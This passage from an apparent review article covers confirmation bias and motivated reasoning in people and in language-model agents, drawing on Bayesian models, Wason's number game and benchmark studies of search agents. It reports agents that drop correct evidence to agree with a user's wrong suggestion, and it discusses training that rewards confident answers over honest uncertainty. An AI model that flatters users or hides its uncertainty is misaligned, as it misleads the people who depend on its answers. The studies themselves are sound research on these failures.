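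Samuel Gershman's *How to never be wrong* (2019) defends people who explain away counter-evidence. A prediction usually depends on auxiliary hypotheses as well as the main theory, so when it fails, either may be wrong, as *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* points out. *When Rituals Fail*, which summarizes Gershman's argument, gives the example of people whose rainmaking ritual brings no rain, and who may conclude that somebody broke a taboo. Gershman argues that Bayes' rule can support such a conclusion if people are confident enough in the main theory.

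In the online shop example, the failures continued after an engineer moved payments to a spare database, which lowered the agent's belief in the database theory from 80% to 33%. An agent that began at 99% would fall only to 93%, and it would be right to conclude that someone had probably set up the spare wrongly. But a second independent test with the same result should lower its belief to 61%, and a third to 16%. An agent that is still at 93% after three such tests isn't following Gershman's argument. The argument also can't justify the initial 99%, which has to come from earlier evidence.

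### Two models that combine the explanations

A particle filter approximates Bayesian reasoning when there are too many hypotheses to track. Gelpí and colleagues used one to model people. The reasoner has a fixed number of particles, each holding one hypothesis and a weight. When evidence arrives, the reasoner multiplies each weight by the probability of that evidence under the particle's hypothesis. Once a few particles hold most of the weight, it draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so weak hypotheses tend to vanish. It then tries out changes to the surviving hypotheses and accepts or rejects each change, a step called rejuvenation.

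With 100 particles, the results are close to those of Bayes' rule. With two, the true hypothesis may be missing, and evidence can't add weight to a hypothesis that no particle represents. An agent that considers only an overloaded database and a faulty disk has the same problem if the cause is something else. The model can also include a motive, which makes the reasoner try out its preferred hypothesis too often during rejuvenation.

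Gelpí and colleagues compared versions of the model with the answers of 314 US adults who did the disease task. The version that fit best used only two particles. Of the participants who saw the AL1 and HY1 results, 44.8% became more confident in their starting view, compared with 30.5% of a control group, but average confidence hardly differed between the groups. Limited resources therefore made people polarize less than Bayes' rule predicts.

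In a second experiment, with 1,206 adults, half of the participants had a stake in the outcome because one of the possible answers would have raised their taxes by 5%. This had no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs, and the model fitted the data better without a motive. The tax was fictional, though, and a threat to someone's health or reputation might have a larger effect. *Patterns of belief perseverance and polarization reflect a resource-rational balance* applied a similar model to four earlier studies, and a modest number of particles again fitted best.

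The variational account instead treats changing one's mind as a trade-off. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, describe a reasoner that starts with a prior p(s) over the possible states of the world, s, and makes an observation, o. It adopts the new belief q(s) that maximizes

U(q, o) + α × E_q[log p(o | s)] − λ × KL(q ‖ p)

U is what the reasoner gains from holding the belief, apart from its accuracy, such as comfort or acceptance by a group. The middle term is the log-probability of the observation averaged over the new belief, so it is higher for beliefs that make the observation likely, and α sets its weight. The last term is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the belief stays the same and grows as the new belief moves further from the old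 one.

The reasoner never changes its mind if λ is extremely large, and adopts whatever belief scores best on the other two terms if λ is close to zero. When α and λ are both 1 and U is constant, the reasoner follows Bayes' rule exactly. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning therefore already includes a penalty for moving away from the prior, and the reasoner becomes too stubborn only when λ is greater than α.

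With two hypotheses, and a U that rises by u as belief in the preferred one goes from 0 to 1, the best belief has a simple form:

new odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(α/λ) × e^(u/λ)

Suppose the shop's agent again has prior odds of 4 to 1 on the database theory and gets a report with a likelihood ratio of 1/8. By Bayes' rule, its probability for the theory should fall to 33%. If the agent has no preference but λ is 2 and α is 1, the probability falls only to 59%. If α and λ are both 1 and the agent prefers the database theory strongly enough to double the odds, the probability falls only to 50%. In both cases the agent is too confident in the theory.

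In Hyland and Albarracin's simulations, λ sets the penalty for changing one's beliefs. Two agents with the same prior and evidence but opposite preferences ended far apart when λ was low and closer together when it was high, because a high penalty also restrains wishful thinking. An agent with a high λ sometimes even chose evidence against its preferred belief, if accepting that evidence required a smaller change. Hyland and Albarracin have not yet tested the model on people.

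### Why the same behaviour can have different causes

The agent that prefers the database theory and ends at 50% behaves like an agent with no preference that started with odds of 8 to 1. This is true whatever report they read, because the preference always doubles the odds. Andrew Little proved a general version of this in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). If researchers can't observe the prior or the motive directly, for any motivated reasoner there is a Bayesian with a different prior who would report the same beliefs.

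In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a related criticism of political experiments. Researchers often show Democrats and Republicans the same study with its conclusion randomly reversed, and they attribute any difference between the parties' ratings to political motives. But randomizing the conclusion doesn't randomize what the participants already believed, and the parties differ in their beliefs as well as their loyalties.

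Researchers need to measure people's beliefs about sources as well as their priors. Someone who thinks vaccines are dangerous and scientists are dishonest can read a favourable study as more evidence of dishonesty. With so many beliefs to adjust, researchers can make a Bayesian explanation fit almost any result after the fact. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* makes this criticism of theories in neuroscience and recommends fixing the priors and the form of approximation before the experiment. Explanations by motive need the same discipline, because a researcher who infers the motive from the bias can also explain any bias.

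A preference that acts each time the agent reads a document is easier to detect, because its effects add up and the belief drifts in a predictable direction. The martingale score from He and colleagues could pick up that drift, but it could not show that a preference caused it, because Rabin and Schrag's reasoner drifts in the same way just by misreading evidence. In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) calls the dispute over whether motives shape human beliefs "far from settled".

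### What could serve as a motive in an AI

Kunda deliberately left open how the mind represents motives. Her definition could therefore apply to an AI agent if something in the agent works like a preference about the outcome of its reasoning.

One candidate is reward in training, where developers adjust a model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If graders score confident diagnoses higher than honest statements of uncertainty, the model may learn to omit uncertainty.

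An agent may also gain from finishing the task. It would then tend to keep the first plausible answer, because any conclusion that let it stop would be enough. Kunda reviews psychological research on a similar motive in people under time pressure, who want to reach some conclusion and care less which one.

A motive to win the user's approval favours whatever the user already thinks, so the direction of the bias can change from one conversation to the next. This makes it the easiest of these candidate motives to test, and experiments on sycophancy have done so.

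The argument for calling such things motives starts from an account on which human motivated reasoning is a product of reinforcement learning in the brain. Correct answers tend to bring rewards, but so do answers that are comfortable or that friends share. The brain learns to predict both kinds of reward and uses the predictions to guide small choices, including what to think about next. When a thought threatens a valued belief, the brain predicts embarrassment and a lot of rethinking, so the person's attention moves elsewhere before they have properly considered it. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, often using scores that mix accuracy with what graders like, so training could produce similar habits of attention in them.

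A habit shaped by reward need not be a motive. Psychologists tell the two apart in animals by making the reward worthless. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food and then loses its taste for that food. If it stops pressing, it was probably pressing to get the food. If it keeps pressing, the pressing has become a habit. A model that agrees with users because agreement was rewarded in training may be like the rat that keeps pressing. The reward explains how the model got the habit, but the model may not be trying to gain anything by agreeing.

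### Three tests

An experimenter can change an agent's resources and stakes far more easily than a person's. The explanations predict different results:

| Source of the bias | More resources | Opposite stake | Same document read under a different stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited resources | Bias shrinks | No change | Same reading |
| A different prior | Bias lasts until the evidence outweighs the prior | No change | Same reading |
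| A motive | Bias can persist | Bias changes direction | Reading may change |
| A habit from training | Bias can persist | Changes only if the new wording triggers the habit | Changes only if the wording triggers the habit |

**Does the bias vanish when the resource limit is lifted?** An experimenter could put every relevant document into the context window, or allow many more searches. It is best to try several resource limits. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) shows that a Bayesian will scrutinize mainly unwelcome evidence only when processing information takes a moderate amount of effort. The bias could therefore disappear when resources are very scarce as well as when they are plentiful.

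It also matters when the agent gets the larger budget. In experiments that Kunda reviews, telling people that they would have to justify their judgments reduced their bias only if they heard this before they saw the evidence. An agent that gets a larger budget after its summary has dropped the counter-evidence may likewise stay wrong. If the bias persists even when the agent has the larger budget from the start, a motive is still only one possible explanation, because a strong prior can have the same effect. In Gelpí and colleagues' simulations, a model with 100 particles and a biased way of trying out hypotheses stayed much further from Bayes' rule than an unbiased model of the same size.

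An experimenter can test whether the bias depends on what the agent stands to gain by resampling the run with different stakes. In one version of the shop's records, the agent installed the library update. In another it installed the latest database upgrade, and in a third it installed neither. If the agent protects its own work, it should blame the database in the first version and the library in the second. The records should describe both installations as equally careful, so that who did the installing isn't evidence about what caused the problem.

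The experimenter should ask for a probability as well as a decision. In Rigoli's model, a person first estimates how likely each hypothesis is and then accepts the one with the higher expected value. In his worked example, someone accepts a hypothesis with a probability of only 20%, because accepting it would be worth 10 if it were true and 2 if it were false. That gives an expected value of 3.6, compared with 2 for the alternative. Rigoli presents this as a model of motivated reasoning, but it is often a sensible way to choose actions. An engineer who thinks a library is only 20% likely to be at fault might still undo its update first, because that takes a minute. An agent shows bias if its probability estimate changes when the stakes change but the evidence doesn't.

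**Does the agent read the same evidence differently when the stakes change?** The experimenter can show the agent only the report on the spare database and ask how likely that report would be under each theory. If its answers imply a likelihood ratio of 1/8 when somebody else installed the library update, but 1/2 when the agent did, the stake has changed how it reads the evidence. If the ratio stays the same but the agent's conclusions in full runs still depend on the stake, the bias must enter elsewhere, for instance in its queries or summaries.

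A habit could look like a motive in both of the tests that change the stake, because a phrase such as "the update you installed" might trigger defensive behaviour that the model learned in training. The experimenter can check for this as psychologists do with rats, by keeping the cue, here the phrase, and removing the gain. For example, the experimenter could tell the agent in its instructions that nobody will review its work and that admitting fault will have no consequences. If the agent believes this and the bias disappears, the agent was probably responding to what it stood to gain. If the bias remains, habit is the more likely explanation.

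## Experiments in artificial worlds where the right answer is known

Tests like these require a task with a known answer and full control over the evidence. On the open web, researchers often can't tell whether an agent wrongly dismissed a document or had good reason to distrust it. Two 2026 experiments avoided this problem by using invented tasks. In the first, language models try to discover a hidden rule about numbers, and the researchers track which evidence the models choose to gather. In the second, agents answer questions from small collections of made-up documents, and the researchers record whether each agent finds the counter-evidence, opens it and answers correctly.

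### Wason's number game

The number game comes from a psychology paper, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". The students made up their own sets of three numbers and wrote down a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only once they felt highly confident.

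Most students first guessed a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. A student with this guess might try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and then try 20, 22, 24. These sets fit both the guess and the true rule, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them and should not make the student favour the guess. Only a set that breaks the guess but fits the true rule, such as 1, 2, 10, can show that the guess is too narrow. Wason chose the rule so that students who looked only for confirming evidence would almost certainly go wrong.

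Six students were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets incompatible with the student's stated reasons by the number compatible with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more sets before announcing a rule, averaging eight, while the 22 averaged fewer than four.

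Some students held on to a rule after hearing it was wrong. In more than half of these cases, the next set they tried still fitted the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One first proposed that the middle number is the mean of the other two, and then proposed the equivalent rule that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two.

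### Language models at the number game

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted the game for eleven language model set-ups, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once with "thinking mode" and once without. In thinking mode, a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. In total, six set-ups used a thinking mode and five did not. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so today's best models may do better.

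Each game began with three numbers that fitted four different rules. The numbers −11, −31 and −41, for example, are all negative, all end in 1, are in descending order, and have the smallest number last. Each of the four rules was the hidden rule in one game, and each model played 80 games. On every turn, the model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether those numbers fitted the hidden rule, but it received no feedback on the guess. A game lasted 45 turns and counted as a success if any guess was right.

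The researchers classified each test by having a language model turn the player's current guess into a short program, which they ran on the numbers the player tested next. A test was compatible if the numbers fitted the guess and incompatible if they didn't. The score was Wason's ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, counted up to the first correct guess. A stated guess is only a rough record of what a model believes. When the researchers resampled one model's guess at 100 points in its games, the new guess agreed with the original about 82% of the time.

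In all eleven set-ups, the model ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with ratios of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking mode to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, and this correlation was statistically significant both with and without thinking mode.

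However, a higher ratio can't explain all the differences in success. Thinking mode raised the success rates of the three Qwen3 models from 6% to 21%, from 23% to 34% and from 33% to 41%, yet the ratio fell for all three. The largest model went from one incompatible test for every two compatible ones to one for every seven. Perhaps thinking mode helped the models draw better conclusions from the answers they got.

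### When a confirming test is a good test

Preferring compatible tests isn't necessarily a bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call it the positive test strategy, which means testing cases one expects to have the property of interest. A positive test can still prove a guess wrong. Suppose a student guesses "numbers that go up by two" but the true rule is "consecutive even numbers". The set 1, 3, 5 fits the guess but gets a "no", which refutes it. Here the guess is too broad, and only positive tests can refute it, since any set that breaks the guess also breaks the rule. If the guess and the rule only partly overlap, sets that fit the guess and sets that break it can both refute it. Wason's game is a special case in which every set that fits the typical guess also fits the true rule, so positive tests never refute the guess.

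Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a guess when nobody knows how the guess relates to the truth. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property. If the guess picks out about the same share, then:

chance that a positive test refutes the guess / chance that a negative test does = (1 − p) / p

Positive tests are therefore the better choice whenever the property is rare. Suppose 50 of an online shop's 1,000 payments failed, and an agent's theory also predicts 50 failures but gets only 25 of them right. If the agent checks a payment it expects to have failed, it has a 50% chance of finding that the payment went through. If it checks one it expects to have gone through, it has only a 25 in 950 chance (2.6%) of finding a failure, so the positive test is 19 times as likely to expose the error.

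Choosing a test that one expects to get a "no" is therefore different from looking for the evidence most likely to prove one wrong. The ratio that Jhaveri and colleagues use measures only the first. Suppose a model is given −11, −31, −41 and guesses "all three are negative" when the hidden rule is "descending". If it then tests −5, −3, −1, the answer is "no", which refutes the guess. But the ratio counts this test as a sign of confirmation bias because the numbers are compatible with the guess. The researchers acknowledge this objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, as Wason's was. However, some of the rules, such as "all three are cube numbers", are narrow.

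In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) dealt with the objection by checking how each guess related to the true rule. Their game uses categories instead of numbers. A model might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, and have to discover that the rule is "animals". For nearly all of the twelve models, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, so negative tests were usually the right ones. Models that relied more on positive tests tended to succeed less often, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of its games, and only 27% of its tests were positive.

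Bertolazzi and colleagues chose starting examples to suggest a rule narrower than the true one. Their result shows that some models keep using positive tests when those tests can't help, but not that the same habit would hurt an agent looking for a rare fault. They also found a different failure, in which a model looks for the wrong kind of rule. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point considered a rule about spelling, such as a shared first letter. A model with this problem needs new hypotheses as well as better tests.

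### Borrowed prompts and further training

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two methods that psychologists had developed to help people with Wason's game. In "Think-in-Opposites", the player picks one feature of the example, tests a set with the opposite feature and sees whether it still fits the rule. In "Dual-Goal", the player looks for two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for all other sets, called MED. The DAX rule is the hidden rule under a new name.

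In the six set-ups with thinking mode, average success rose from 42% to 56%, averaged over the two prompts, and the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests also rose. In the other five, the Think-in-Opposites prompt raised average success from 19% to 25%, while the Dual-Goal prompt lowered it from 19% to 13%. Neither prompt changed the ratio significantly in these five.

Dual-Goal may work without making anyone more willing to challenge a guess. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which the DAX and MED labels greatly improved people's success, even though participants ran fewer negative tests than usual. Participants treated the labels as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests of each. A positive test of the MED rule is also an incompatible test of the DAX rule, so a language model that did the same could raise its ratio while still looking only for "yes" answers.

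A smaller experiment suggests that much of the difficulty lies in thinking of the right rule. The researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules, told them all were equally likely and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of incompatible tests, but success rose only from 69% to 78% for the smallest model and by two points or less for the others. The researchers think the task was too easy for the choice of test to make much difference. Another possibility is that, in the full game, a surprising result helps mainly by prompting the model to think of new rules, which it doesn't need to do when it is given a list of them.

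The researchers also tried to make the better habit last without the prompt. They trained Qwen3 models on tests that a model had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then had them play with new rules and no prompt. The 32-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 41% to 64%. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 21% to 35% when it learned from its own tests, a gain just short of statistical significance, and to 59% when it learned from the larger model's tests.

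Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. In the "Blicket test", a player puts objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on. After training on the number game alone, the larger model's success rate rose from 57% to 77%, but the smaller model hardly improved. On difficult mathematics problems, where a model could try again after being told its answer was wrong, the share of problems the smaller model solved in one set rose from 33% to 60%, but the larger model's gains were not significant. The mathematics result is less direct evidence about confirmation bias, because the experimenter supplied the counter-evidence.

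In both games the feedback is short, reliable and impossible to miss. The experiments therefore show how models choose evidence, but give little indication of whether an agent would find, open or accept a document that contradicts its beliefs.

### Search agents in fictional worlds

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, followed agents through all of these steps. The two Amazon Web Services researchers generated 1,000 fictional worlds. Each world has one question and 19 to 29 documents about invented people and events, so an agent can't answer from memory. A typical document is 17 or 18 words long. The program that wrote the documents also recorded which answer each one supports, so the researchers could tell what an agent had found and opened without interpreting its reasoning.

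They tested ten models: five from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and three from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Z.AI and MiniMax. Every agent could search by keyword, which returned up to three titles with nine-word snippets, and could open a document in full. Searches and document openings both counted towards a fixed limit.

In one world, the agent has to answer who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Of the 20 documents, three name Ines Ashdown, who is the right answer, two name Maren Morrow, and 15 are irrelevant. The first search always returns the same three documents: one naming Morrow, one naming Ashdown and one that is irrelevant. The two versions of the test differ in whether the Morrow or the Ashdown document comes first. Nothing else on the page changes, so a consistent difference between the agent's answers in the two versions must come from the order.

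The agent can take only three actions. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched once, opened the Morrow document and then the Ashdown document, and reported that the sources disagreed. The graders recorded this as no choice.

Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models adopt the wrong answer more often. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5, which declined to choose in 89% of its runs, to 66 points for MiniMax M2.5. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that the direction of the effect was unclear.

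Models went wrong at different points. Claude Opus 5 and MiniMax M2.5 each faced 200 different worlds of this kind with the wrong document first. Claude Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of them. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but did in 43% of the others. MiniMax M2.5 opened such a document in 181 worlds and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of those.

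Xiao and Yu also gave the agents all five relevant documents in full, with no searching. Here the order of the evidence had a detectable effect, of 7.5 points, on only one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. The two conditions differ in more than searching, so this comparison doesn't establish that searching makes agents more sensitive to order. An agent that uses its three actions on one search and two documents sees one source for each answer, which is a tie, while an agent given all five documents can see that three of them favour Ashdown. In the full-document condition, agents also don't need to use actions to open documents, and the researchers shuffled the documents after the first one separately for each version.

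The tie also makes the order effect weak evidence of entrenchment. An agent with equally good evidence on both sides has to either decline to answer or break the tie, and following the search ranking is one way to break it. The agents also hadn't formed a belief before they saw the results page. The experiment does show that an arbitrary ranking can determine an agent's answer, even when the agent has read documents on both sides.

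### Following a dead end

An agent that has already done some work has more reason to favour one line of inquiry. People often persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. To test for a similar effect in agents, Xiao and Yu put fake records of earlier searches in the agent's context window.

In the example world, the agent must find the organization founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials. Four documents lead to the answer. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, Dagny Hollman led that delegation, she founded an organization in Harrowgate in 1951, and its name was Cobalt Laboratories. A separate trail leads from the organizing committee to Ilsa Kalvane and a company called Meridian Analytics, but it has no connection to the answer. The fake record shows the agent making ten searches along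 this second trail. The user then asks it to continue from where it left off.

A long record could distract an agent regardless of its content, so the researchers wrote a neutral record, also of ten searches and almost the same length, about irrelevant people and companies. They counted a run as switching to the productive trail if at least one new search returned mostly documents from that trail.

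With no record, every model switched every time, and the neutral record changed this only for Qwen3-Next. The dead-end record reduced switching in eight of the nine models tested. The researchers couldn't test Fable 5 because its safety filter blocks fake records. Seven of the eight dropped 3.6 to 17.4 points from the neutral record, so they still switched in more than 80% of runs. Qwen3-Next fell from 87% with the neutral record to 23.5% with the dead-end record. Since the two records were nearly the same length, the difference comes from their content.

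In an exploratory version, the agents did the searching themselves. Xiao and Yu rigged the first five searches to favour the dead end, then let the search tool work normally. Many agents stopped before they reached a normal search. Qwen3-Next reached one in only 25 of 200 runs, but it switched direction in 24 of those. Its main problem in this version was stopping too early rather than refusing to change direction. Opus 5 kept searching in nearly every run and switched in 85% of them.

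### Whose work was it?

People may stick with a failing plan partly because they feel responsible for it. If agents did the same, they would abandon their own work more slowly than someone else's. Xiao and Yu tested this by giving agents a written summary of the same dead-end searches, described either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in switching for any of the ten models. The largest gap was for Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points less often when the work was described as someone else's, the opposite of the effect expected if it felt responsible for its own work.

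The simplest explanation is that the contents of the record steer the next search. A list of queries about the organizing committee makes another such query more likely, whoever wrote the list. The agents also had little reason to defend the earlier work, because nobody had praised it, planned to review it or asked who was to blame. A summary may have less influence than a full record of searches. Several models appear to have switched in every run under both descriptions, in which case they could not have shown a difference.

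The comparison is close to the test proposed earlier, in which an experimenter changes only who installed the library update. It is evidence against the idea that agents defend any work described as theirs, but they might still defend it when admitting a mistake has consequences.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Xiao and Yu used another 200 worlds to study seeded hypotheses. In one, the agent has to work out who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents correctly attribute them to Dagny Vantiel, and three others attribute them to Maren Corvane. The first three are first-hand records from the time, while the others were written later. Counting sources gives a tie, so the agent has to notice which ones are more reliable.

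In one version, the user asks only the question. In another, the user adds that they believe the answer is Maren Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. The agent can take eight actions. In the table, each arrow runs from the result without the suggestion to the result with it. "Found" means at least one document supporting the right answer appeared in the search results. The last column covers only the runs in which the agent opened such a document.

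| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Found counter-evidence | Opened it | Opened it but gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
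| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |

The two OpenAI models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. In the few runs where Sol opened a document supporting the right answer, it never chose the wrong answer. Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but often didn't open it. GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 found and opened it about as often as before, but were much more likely to give the wrong answer afterwards. MiniMax M2.5 had mainly the same problem, though it also opened the counter-evidence somewhat less often. Each document was about one sentence long, so reading it can't have been difficult.

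The three models with no detected loss show that a wrong suggestion doesn't have to mislead an agent that can search. (The researchers excluded Fable 5 here as well, because the number of empty responses depended on whether there was a suggestion.)

The failure to find evidence is partly due to the search tool, which matches keywords, so a query containing "Maren Corvane" returns documents that mention her. When the user suggested the wrong answer, the share of Luna's queries containing the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%, and the share of its searches that returned more documents for the wrong answer than for the right one rose from 40% to 84%. Xiao and Yu point out that they can't separate a preference for the suggested answer from this repetition of the user's words.

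Searching for the suggested name is also an obvious way to do what the user asked. But this positive test is a poor one here, because each world contains three documents that support the wrong answer, and the search finds them whichever answer is true. An agent that treats these documents as a fair sample makes the same mistake as the overconfident agent in the ten-document example.

Even when an agent reads the counter-evidence and keeps the suggested answer, the cause could be something other than confirmation bias. A user's opinion is some evidence, and an agent that sees three documents on each side might reasonably use it to break the tie. The agent might also tend to agree with users, which later experiments on sycophancy examine more directly. Xiao and Yu asked agents to state their own guess before searching, but the effects were small and inconsistent, and the only clear change was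 a 9.5-point improvement for GLM-5. Because agents have no prior information about these invented people, they have little reason to rely on their own guesses. The comparison therefore can't show whether agents give users' opinions more weight than their own.

### Telling the agent to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tested an obvious remedy for overlooked counter-evidence by instructing six of the models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. The user still suggested the wrong answer in these runs. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with runs without the instruction.

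| Model | Change in runs that opened counter-evidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The remedy helped Sol, Luna and Qwen3-Next, which had been failing to find or open the counter-evidence. They opened it more often, and their accuracy rose by about the same amount. Sonnet 4.6 did not need the remedy.

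When told to look for evidence against the user's suggestion, GLM-5 became far more accurate but opened hardly any more counter-evidence. It had already been opening that evidence in 74% of its runs without the instruction, so the instruction must mostly have changed how it used the evidence. Perhaps the instruction led the model to question the suggestion.

MiniMax M2.5 read more counter-evidence and did worse. Xiao and Yu don't identify the cause, but the design of the worlds suggests one. The instruction refers to whatever answer the agent currently favours, so an agent that already has the right answer goes looking for evidence against it, which three documents supply. If the agent can't tell a first-hand record from a later one, it has no good way to resolve the conflict, however many documents it reads.

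A second instruction told agents to open at least one source for each candidate answer they had seen. It helped Sol and Luna about half as much as the first instruction and did almost nothing for Qwen3-Next. This makes sense for Sol and Luna, because an agent that has never seen the right answer has no second candidate to read about. MiniMax M2.5 again became less accurate, this time by 12.5 points.

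## Studies of retrieval and web search with real documents

Unlike in Xiao and Yu's invented worlds, an agent searching real documents may already remember an answer, and a single page can run to thousands of words. Many search tools match meanings as well as keywords, so the phrasing of a query can affect the results in less obvious ways.

### How the wording of a query selects its answer

These tools turn the query and each document into embeddings, the lists of numbers described earlier. They usually rank documents by cosine similarity:

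sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the lists for the query and the document. The score is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. As with the scoring formula described earlier, the score is higher for documents that share the query's topic and phrasing, whichever side they take.

An agent could try to avoid this by searching for arguments on only one side. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments that either supported or attacked it. Qwen3-Embedding-8B returned arguments for the wrong side 39.7% of the time. A model that matched only the topic would do so about 50% of the time if both sides were equally common. Re-ranking the results with a slower model lowered the error only to 38.5%. On another test set, further training reduced wrong-side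 results from 33.5% to 3.9%, but 11.7% of the results then took the right side on the wrong claim. More varied training examples lowered that share to 7.8%.

An agent that searches for "evidence against the database theory" may therefore get a page of evidence for it. Searching for a specific rival explanation, such as the payment library, would probably work better, but the agent has to think of that explanation first.

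The claims and framing in a query affect which documents a retriever returns. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, wrote 3,723 pairs of political questions, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning question in each pair about the same aspect of a news story. In one pair, the left-leaning question was whether a higher minimum wage would be a fair way to lift nearly a million people out of poverty, and the right-leaning question was whether it would unfairly eliminate about 500,000 jobs. They searched a collection with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles on each story. All five embedding models and a keyword-matching baseline returned results that leaned towards the politics of the question. The same happened with real questions from Reddit.

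The paired questions differ in what they ask about as well as in attitude, so part of the difference in results may be appropriate. For example, an article about job losses is relevant to a question about job losses. Tang and colleagues found that most of the gap remained after they adjusted for differences in vocabulary, but the remaining gap could still come from differences in what the questions ask about.

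Both sets of results would occur if a retriever matched the claim in a query but largely ignored the instruction about it. If retrievers do work this way, a query that presupposes something false will tend to return documents that presuppose it too, even when the agent is searching for criticism.

A retriever can also favour an answer that the query never mentions, because developers build many embedding models from language models that have already learned facts. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, measured how strongly each of eight retrievers expected a particular answer:

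x = log p(expected answer) − log p(alternative answer)

The researchers obtained the probabilities by asking the underlying model to complete a sentence about the subject before it saw any documents. They then had each retriever score two one-sentence passages that differed only in the answer. The larger x was, the more the retriever favoured the passage with the expected answer, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. In a harder test, the passage with the expected answer didn't address the question. For a query about George Washington's siblings, such a passage might name the expected sibling but describe some other relationship. The correlations were lower, at 0.13 to 0.30, but still positive for every retriever.

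This preference often helps, since the expected answer in these tests was usually the true one. It does harm when the facts have changed or when several answers are valid. In a separate test where every answer was valid, the retrievers still ranked the familiar one higher. An agent and a retriever trained on similar data could share an outdated belief, and the agent might then treat the search results as independent confirmation. The main tests used short, artificial passages, so the size of the effect on ordinary web pages is uncertain.

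*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding-based retrievers rank documents higher when they are short, mention the subject early or match the query's exact wording. These biases have nothing to do with beliefs, but the study found that they can outweigh whether a document contains the answer.

### People who search narrowly

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of how similar problems affect people, with 9,906 participants in total. In the "narrow search effect," people's beliefs influence their search terms, and search tools return results that closely match those terms.

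In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term for each. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction. The direction correlated only weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). In another study, 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they had written their search term to confirm what they believed, and excluding that 8% hardly changed the result. This suggests that people can search narrowly without wanting to be proved right, although they may not notice or admit that they want this.

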